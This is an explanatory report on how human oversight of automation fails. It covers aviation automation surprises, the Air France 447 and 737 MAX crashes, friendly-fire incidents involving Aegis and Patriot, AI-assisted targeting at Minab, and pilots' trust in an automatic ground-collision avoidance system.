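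Operators lose manual skill without practice. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. That person also has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

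Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. A pilot whose autopilot suddenly disconnects may have only seconds to work out what the aircraft is doing.

People can't simply watch more carefully, either. Bainbridge cited experiments which found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on something that rarely changes for only about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Operators who are required to keep a log may still write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

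Her deepest objection is to machines that employers install to make decisions better or faster than people can. No person can check such decisions as quickly as the machine makes them. An operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough for this either.

Zacharias's slides include a calculation of how often a person and a machine fail together. Suppose the machine is right in 85% of cases and the person in 90%. If each can correct the other's mistakes, and their mistakes are independent, the pair fails only when both are wrong, which is 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% of cases. But a person who has drifted into trusting the machine does not make independent mistakes. If that person misses everything the machine gets wrong, the failure rate goes back up to the machine's own 15%.

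Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and reports no new experiment. The 2014 meta-analysis supports her argument, since more automation went with worse performance after a breakdown. But pilots may have more control over their attention than her half-hour limit suggests. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, cite a study in which pilots' minds sometimes wandered while they monitored, but the pilots seemed able to suppress this when they expected a short, important period.

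She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. That makes the staff savings less attractive than they look, because the remaining people have to practise for events they may never face.

### What pilots miss in the simulator

In a survey from the late 1980s, about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods got broadly similar answers about the 737-300. But only 135 of the 887 pilots they approached replied, and those who had run into problems may have been more likely to reply.

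Sarter and Woods tested 20 pilots in a simulator. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 for an airline, and six were about to finish their training on it. Most of the pilots managed routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a landing approach, but they did much worse in unusual situations.

In answer to one test question, 20 pilots described how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, this throttle pushes the levers to take-off power, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it. Because the pilots were only describing what they would do, and two of them said they would hold the levers back by hand, the test shows a gap in knowledge but does not give a rate of failed take-offs.

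Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) later tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots spent an average of only 2.5% of the time looking at the mode labels, according to *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the US aviation regulator. They mostly watched what the aircraft was doing, such as its speed and altitude. The experimenters also displayed false mode labels three times, and a change to the cruise altitude put the autopilot into a mode that would not start the descent.

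| Test | Pilots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 20 on the 737-300 | 4 disconnected the automatic throttle without prompting |
| Leave the automatic approach mode | 20 on the 737-300 | 3 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
| Notice a false mode label | 20 on the 747-400 | 10 to 12 looked at it each time, but only one pilot noticed the error, on one occasion |
| Correct a mode that prevents the descent | 20 on the 747-400 | 4 did so in time |

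Of the 16 pilots who did not correct the mode before the descent, nine had looked at the label. Mumaw and Billman take this to mean that these pilots either did not register the label or did not know what it implied. Telling those nine to look at the display more often would have helped little.

The 2.5% figure also needs context, because a label of a few letters takes little time to read and airliners have two pilots. In another simulator study that Sarter reviews, with ten crews, at least one pilot was looking at the mode labels for about 12% of the flight. But in a further study, the pilots never looked at the label to check about 40% of the 418 recorded mode changes. They were no more likely to check a change they had made themselves than one the system had made.

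Pilots who miss a label tend to discover a problem from the movement of the aircraft. Woods and Sarter warn that this may leave too little time to recover. The delay matters much more close to the ground than at cruising altitude.

### How often surprises happen in service

Simulator scenarios contain deliberate traps, so they cannot show how common surprises are on ordinary flights. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that the average pilot has about three surprises a year. The typical pilot in the sample flew 28 flights a month, which makes the rate roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Fewer than 10% of the cases put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or altitude, and one case led to damage.

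Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours. De Boer and Hurts concluded that the surprises come from complicated systems and displays more than from errors in pilots' thinking.

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two explanations. Pilots may trust the machine too much and stop checking it, or they may try to make sense of the situation but lack the knowledge to predict what the machine will do. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 38 (21%) blamed excessive trust or complacency, and 59% said the event had not changed their trust in the system. De Boer and Dekker consider this evidence for the second explanation.

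The evidence is weaker than it looks. Pilots most often named a system malfunction as the cause (63% of cases). De Boer and Dekker count these answers as a lack of understanding, arguing that aircraft systems rarely fail. Their interpretation is plausible, but the pilots themselves reported malfunctions. People are also bad at recognizing their own complacency. Although 89% of pilots said they had discovered the surprise themselves, a survey cannot include cases where nobody noticed that the system was in the wrong mode.

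Even so, the rate of harm is low. Woods and Sarter attribute this partly to pilots' skill in catching problems and partly to serious accidents requiring several things to go wrong together. They use the phrase "going sour" for accidents in which a small, recoverable event worsens through a series of miscommunications between crew and machine.

### Air France 447: an abrupt handover

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The official account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau.

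Just after 2:10 in the morning, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to what Airbus calls alternate law, as AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) recounts. Alternate law lacks the computer protection that prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft in normal law.

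The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot lowered the nose enough to recover.

As the aircraft fell, the measured airspeed dropped so low that the computers treated the stall sensor readings as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again, whereas raising it silenced the warning. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea within four and a half minutes of the first failure, killing all 228 people on board, the Flight Safety Foundation (2012) reports.

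According to FlightGlobal, the BEA attributed the co-pilot's excessive first inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". Startle may well explain the first seconds, but it cannot easily explain the following minutes, when the crew did not understand what the aircraft was doing even though the airspeed readings had largely returned.

Bainbridge's account fits this accident closely. When the automation could not handle the situation, it handed control to people who had little practice in it. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The authorities knew that the probes could ice up but had not made replacing them mandatory. Either better probes or better training might have prevented the crash with the same level of automation.

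### The Boeing 737 MAX: a function that crews did not know about

In the 737 MAX crashes, the automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added a function called MCAS. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

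Indonesia's accident investigators published their final report on the first crash in October 2019. Mechanics had fitted a Lion Air aircraft with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew, with another pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely. Their written report left out important details, including that they had switched off the motor.

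The following morning, 29 October 2018, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. The false reading set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. When the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain raised it with the trim switch on his control column, but each time MCAS reactivated a few seconds later. He countered it more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

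After this crash, Boeing and the US regulator warned airlines about the fault and reminded pilots how to switch off the tail motor. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed shortly after take-off. The crew used the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual wheel too hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS, while their American and French counterparts argued that the final report gave too little attention to how the crew had handled the aircraft.

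In September 2019, US safety investigators examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and counter it promptly. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, without the other alarms a failed sensor would set off. Real crews had to find the cause among several simultaneous warnings.

The Lion Air crew did not know about MCAS, which made their task much harder, but the Ethiopian crash happened despite a warning and a written procedure. Both crashes began with a design that let one false reading repeatedly move a powerful control.

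### More automation, fewer accidents

Accident rates have fallen as cockpits have become more automated, which suggests that automation has not made flying more dangerous overall. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a nearly 40-fold improvement. The later period includes both MAX crashes.

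Automation does not explain all of the improvement, because engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training also got better. In Airbus's accident statistics, which allow a closer comparison, jets whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits have a lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than the previous generation. These jets are also newer in other ways, and Airbus has an interest in the result, but the lower rate is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the added automation did more harm than good.

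Nobody counted surprises consistently over those decades, so the falling accident rate does not show that they have become rarer. The Dutch survey found that complex modes produce more surprises, so automation that adds complexity may cause more of them. Most surprises do no damage, and automation also prevents some accidents. A larger share of the remaining accidents will probably involve crews misunderstanding the automation, even if more automation does not increase the overall danger.

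### What training and displays can fix

The most direct remedy is to change the machine. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and never pushes the nose down harder than pilots can pull it up. A single false reading can no longer start the sequence that led to the two crashes, even if the crew knows nothing about MCAS.

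Experience and training fix some problems but not others. In Sarter and Woods's simulator test, five of the six newcomers, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots, entered new flight data at least once and then forgot to switch on the mode that would use it. However, experience made a large difference to only three of the tasks. De Boer and Dekker quote a US aviation safety team, which concluded that training could be better but had not eliminated errors with flight management systems.

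Airlines also have a commercial reason to keep training short. Woods and Sarter found that when training methods improved, airlines tended to teach the same material in less time instead of teaching more. Some of the learning therefore happens on passenger flights. The Flight Safety Foundation cites a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had been flying in regular airline service for about three months.

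The kind of practice also matters. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two groups of ten airline pilots to handle the same kinds of failure. One group practised in predictable scenarios and the other in varied, unpredictable ones. The second group did better in a later test with a failure that neither group expected. The experiment was small, but it supports Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies for events that nobody can specify in advance. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) also argues that training and procedures work only because people adapt them, even though they are usually meant to make people less variable.

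Better displays can help people notice when the automation changes mode. In a 1999 experiment by Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter, flight instructors wore a wrist device that vibrated at each mode change. They detected more of the unexpected changes, and detected them faster, than instructors who had only the visual labels. Cranfield University's *How eye tracking technology could improve safety on the flight deck* proposes putting green rectangles around the quantities the automation is controlling, so that the information appears where pilots already look. With either approach, a pilot who notices the change may still not know what the new mode will do.

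Systems that follow written rules are the easiest to explain. Boeing could have described MCAS to pilots in a paragraph. Zacharias warns that neural networks, which learn from examples, do not reason in ways people recognise, often cannot produce explanations for their decisions, and may change as they learn. A pilot can memorise the conditions that trigger a mode change, but a learned system may have no such list of conditions to memorise. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis suggests that an AI's explanations help mainly when people also find out which of its answers were right. Operators of learned systems may therefore need regular practice on cases with known outcomes, including cases where the system fails.

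## What goes wrong when weapon crews cannot check the machine in time?

Weapon crews make fatal mistakes when they fire before they can check their beliefs about a target against other information. The most obvious cause is lack of time, but in several well-documented cases the crew also had no independent information, overlooked a correct reading in front of them, or did not know what the weapon would do next. In some of these cases, a few more seconds would have made little difference.

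### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system recorded radar data and operators' button presses. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used these records to reconstruct the seven minutes and eight seconds between first detection and impact.

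The cruiser was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. One of the ship's guns had failed, and the ship heeled sharply as it turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other.

| Minutes after detection | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
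|---|---|---|
| 0 | Contact 47 nautical miles (87 km) away, sending a civilian code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 3 | 34 miles away, at 6,160 feet | Reported an F-14 after one operator saw a military code |
| 4 | 29 miles away, at 7,000 feet | One officer called out that it might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge |
| 5 | 20 miles away, at about 10,000 feet | The captain held fire, although he had planned to shoot at this distance |
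| 6 | 15 miles away, at 11,000 feet | A sailor began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 7 | 10 miles away, at 12,950 feet and still climbing | The ship fired two missiles |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The device that read such codes picked up signals from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand as a contact moved. He had left it set on the airport, and atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

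The false report of a descent is harder to explain. The captain and his senior officers watched large screens that could show a contact's identity, course and speed, but not its current altitude, which appeared as a number on a smaller readout at each console. The sailor who called out the descent should have seen the number rising on his own readout. The officer who advised the captain on air threats also had the number in front of him, but passed on the report without looking. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report, but that was enough time to check the number, which takes a second or two.

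Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but the recordings showed the aircraft above 12,000. Medical officers who interviewed them suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack see the evidence as fitting one. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, wrote of "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

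Ding (2024) places more of the blame on the design in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents. An engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued for an indicator of whether a contact was climbing or descending. Without one, operators in battle had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper. The Navy's main contribution at the specification stage was to review a document and attend one meeting of a few hours.

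Ding also describes a possible confusion over track numbers. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The computer then gave it 4131, the number another US ship was using for it, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft about to land on a carrier. Anyone who entered the old number would have seen the altitude of a different aircraft, and Aegis gave no alert about the change. The inquiry's timeline offers some support for this account. About two minutes before the launch, one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a contact 110 miles away, but this doesn't establish that the sailor who reported the descent made the same mistake.

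Accounts differ on whether the computer or the crew was at fault. Armed Forces Journal's *The autonomy paradox* (2011) says that Aegis identified the airliner as a fighter and that the tired crew was reluctant to override it. According to the official findings, however, Aegis does not identify aircraft types, and a crew member attached the F-14 label. The military was investigating itself and had reason to defend both the ship and its equipment, but witnesses on a second ship, USS Sides, also saw the aircraft climbing. The captain of Sides recalled judging it no threat.

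Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching and ignoring warnings. But he recommended redesigning the displays so that a captain could pick out vital information, including whether an aircraft was climbing.

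The captain was in the loop because the missiles could not be launched until he turned a key. But he learned of the threat only 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time directing the gun battle. He let his air-defence officer manage the air picture and stepped in only to overrule him. This was management by exception, with a person in the machine's role. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

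### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main missile system for defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a former air-defence officer who worked with older missiles, draws on more than 35 years of experience with Patriot as an engineering psychologist.

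According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Early studies found that the mode's rules handled unusual or ambiguous cases too poorly for use against aircraft, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step.

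Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, a unit's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed firing in self-defence, and a British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Their missile killed both men in the Tornado. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot fired a missile that destroyed the radar unit but hurt no one.

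Commanders wanted targets checked again before any more shots, so they had units put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. About a week later, interference between radars produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing several units from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them prepared, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once at whatever the computer has selected, and one did. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the hit killed the pilot.

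The standby order, meant to keep people in control, created a new way to fire by mistake. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Hawley had warned about this use of the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army had instead shortened training, put less experienced people at the consoles and encouraged them to trust the system without question. The commander of the air-defence school described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

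Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference. The equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly, so even an expert would have had little basis for overruling the computer. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in training. The two explanations are compatible for the Tornado, because a crew who knew about the fault would have had reason to doubt the computer's classification. For the F/A-18, knowing which mode the units were in would have been enough.

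The Army has since added similar incidents to its training and taught operators how to question the computer's classification. Hawley reports that comparable errors still occurred in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Incidents at sea since 2017

Confusion over who or what is in control can also cause accidents when no weapon is fired. In August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. About an hour earlier, according to Ding, the commander had switched the steering system to a backup mode that removed safeguards and let several stations take control. He had got used to this mode partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions during trials. The crew then lost track of which station controlled which propeller.

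Drone boats have had similar problems in tests. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one had stalled during a US Navy trial off California the month before. While officials tried to fix its software, a second drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters attributed both incidents to a mix of software failures and human error. The failures involved navigation and control, so they suggest that the systems are immature but don't show how such boats would choose targets.

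In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea as the jet was returning to its carrier. Both aviators ejected and survived. As on Vincennes, a person made the decision to fire. The Navy's inquiry, published a year later, found that the crew had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile and that the decision was wrong given the information the captain had. It cited poor awareness and teamwork in the ship's combat centre and problems with the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft.

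### AI-assisted targeting in Iran and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces planned with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Maven suggests targets, helps staff rank them and recommends weapons, which cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. Maven also takes in document summaries from language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

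On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182. Most of the dead were children. The US military had not officially accepted responsibility by September. But officials told reporters in March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to an American strike and an error in the target intelligence, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

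The best-supported explanation is an outdated record. According to CNN reporting summarised by Particle News, the school stood at a Revolutionary Guard base, and a US intelligence database still listed the building as military although it had been a school since at least 2016. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Three sources later told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

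AI's role is less certain. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed human analysts. They said the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that the military had compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Those reviewers had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared new images with old ones.

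In September, Bloomberg published a different account by officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, who listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings, but its headline overstates them. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, which could mean that the software found the target or only that it moved an old entry up the list.

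The military says that people made the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike. Investigators submitted their findings in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. An official quoted by KEYT attributed the delay to having to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Without the full findings, nobody outside the government can tell whether the strike would have gone ahead if Maven had not been used.

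Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

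Some critics also cite Maven's accuracy. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. Those figures are too old to describe the software used in 2026. They also measure object recognition in images, which may have had nothing to do with a fixed site already in a database.

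Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check could have caught the error at Minab, because an internet search revealed the school. But it would not help if staff could dismiss the alert as easily as they reportedly dismissed the earlier warnings.

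### How approval becomes nominal

Hawley notes that US policy has long required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, but nobody has clearly defined the term. He says that in practice the requirement could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console. In his view, an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is effectively fully automatic.

The time available for each decision is one limit, as with the missile-defence time budgets. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many reviewers can work in parallel and start days earlier, so the time spent on each target can't be worked out from that rate. It depends on staffing. In an invented example where a proper check takes 30 minutes, a thousand targets need 500 hours of work, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. With 20 people, each target gets less than ten minutes. If a faster planning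 tool produces more targets for the same staff, a thorough review can become a quick one without any change to the rules.

More time helps little if the reviewer sees only the data the machine used. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong because of old records. A reviewer who looks at fresh images might catch ten of them, but one who rereads the same records, however carefully, will probably approve all 20. This may have happened at Minab if the reviewers had no current images. It can happen whether software or a person proposed the target.

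The person must also know what an approval will do. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready had authority over the weapon, but he did not realise that his order would fire it. A ship's captain or a targeting officer must also be able to refuse without being blamed for slowing the operation, which is difficult when commanders measure success by the number of strikes.

An armed force could test whether its approval step works by inserting known errors into exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they approve wrong targets almost as often as right ones, the step protects almost nobody, and automation bias may be one reason.

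### People also misidentify targets

Removing automation would not remove these errors. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

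No computer had recommended the target. The soldiers were 20 hours into a firefight. Much like the crew of Vincennes, they expected an attack and heard several reports that agreed. Such reports can look like independent confirmation even when the people making them have already heard what to expect.

Ramos still wants a person to make the decision to kill in close combat. He thinks software could have helped by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions. In his view, autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but a machine cannot judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Human judgement failed in his own case, so the case better supports his claim that software could have helped than his claim that a machine cannot make such judgements. It doesn't show whether a machine would have done better.

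Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that some situations require a high level of automation. Many ballistic missiles arriving at once could overwhelm operators who insist on examining each one. He warns that people can trust a machine too little as well as too much, and that missiles may get through if operators restrain the defence too tightly.

### What accident counts leave out

A list of accidents cannot show whether automated weapons make more mistakes than people, because it leaves out the times each decided correctly. Even Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends on what one counts. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft shot down in 11 engagements, or 18%. Ding includes an F-16 that a radar locked on to but no missile hit, and counts three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%.

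Both figures describe how often a Patriot engagement was a mistake. A pilot would want to know how often Patriot shoots at a friendly aircraft that flies past. If 10,000 friendly flights (an invented number) had passed within range, two losses would be a rate of 0.02%. A fair comparison would need the real number of flights and the corresponding rate for crews who identified aircraft by hand in similar conditions. For Vincennes, part of the background traffic is known. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Omani air traffic control centre in one week that July.

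The usual lists also leave out near misses. In June 1988, the USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and almost collided with another airliner.

Accidents also include failures to fire, which a tally of aircraft shot down by mistake would miss. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot unit failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its computer had been running for so long that a timing error had made its tracking inaccurate. Engineers had already written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer.

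The number of strikes matters as well as the error rate. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but lets a force carry out three times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes rises by half. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the additional strikes achieve, which the error rate does not measure.

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they did not fire at anything else either. Hawley points out that Air Force approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, and that the units were lucky no more missiles arrived.

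## Do operators trust machines that act on their own?

Operators can come to trust a machine that acts on its own, even one that takes the controls from them. The best evidence comes from a US Air Force system that stops fighters from flying into the ground. Pilots resisted it for years, but by the third year of a field study almost all trusted it. When researchers ask operators about automation in general, or about weapons they have never used, many still want a person to decide. Operators can also trust a machine wrongly, as the Patriot crews of 2003 did after training that encouraged them not to question the system.

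### Measuring trust

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to someone or something else. Trust in this sense is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people. One standard questionnaire about robots has 14 items, and a person's trust score is the average of their answers. Questionnaires are cheap and can reach many people, but what people say about a machine may differ from how they would use it.

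Researchers measure reliance by counting how often operators leave a function switched on, follow its advice or override it. These counts can be a misleading measure of trust. A pilot may leave a system on only because the squadron requires it, or switch off a trusted system because it doesn't suit a particular manoeuvre.

Researchers can record physiological signals, such as eye movements and heart rate, without interrupting the task. A pilot who keeps checking on the autopilot may distrust it. But fear, a heavy workload or bad weather can produce similar signals.

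None of these measures shows whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the machine's reliability in the situation at hand. Suppose a targeting aid makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. One officer accepts the 90 right ones and rejects the ten wrong ones. Another accepts 90 at random, on average 81 right ones and nine wrong ones. Both override the aid 10% of the time and might give it the same score on a questionnaire, but only the first can tell when to trust it. Measuring calibration therefore requires a record of when the machine was right. Experimenters have this record because they create the errors themselves, but armed forces often don't have one.

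### A system that takes the controls

Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) with the Air Force and NASA to address the main cause of death among F-16 pilots, which is flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force figures in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Some of these pilots faint in a tight turn, when the acceleration drains blood from the brain. Others lose track of which way is up or concentrate on a target for too long.

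The system uses the aircraft's position and performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether a collision is imminent. If so, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the normal force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the manoeuvre or switch the system off beforehand. The pilot is on the loop if conscious and given enough time to react, and out of the loop if unconscious.

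Earlier devices only warned the pilot. Lyons and colleagues explain that such devices are prone to false alarms, that pilots can misread the warnings or respond with the wrong manoeuvre, and that an unconscious pilot can't respond at all.

Engineers had been working on an automatic system since at least 1983. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots despite the system's potential to save their lives. Wright-Patterson AFB's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* quotes Joseph Lyons, the Air Force psychologist who led much of the research, as saying that pilots initially "did not really like" a technology that takes full control of their aircraft.

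Poor performance in tests was not the reason. By autumn 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighter units. If the pull-ups were independent, this record would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.2%. But it measures whether a pull-up works once the system starts it, and pilots worried more about the system starting one when they didn't want it to.

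### Why it waits until the last moment

An unwanted pull-up at 5 g would spoil an attack run, and in close formation it could cause a collision. Unwanted activations can easily outnumber useful ones because aircraft rarely come close to hitting the ground. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one flight in 100,000 would hit the ground without the system, and that the system activates needlessly on one flight in 1,000. Pilots would then experience 100 needless activations for every life-saving one. Many would switch the system off and lose its protection.

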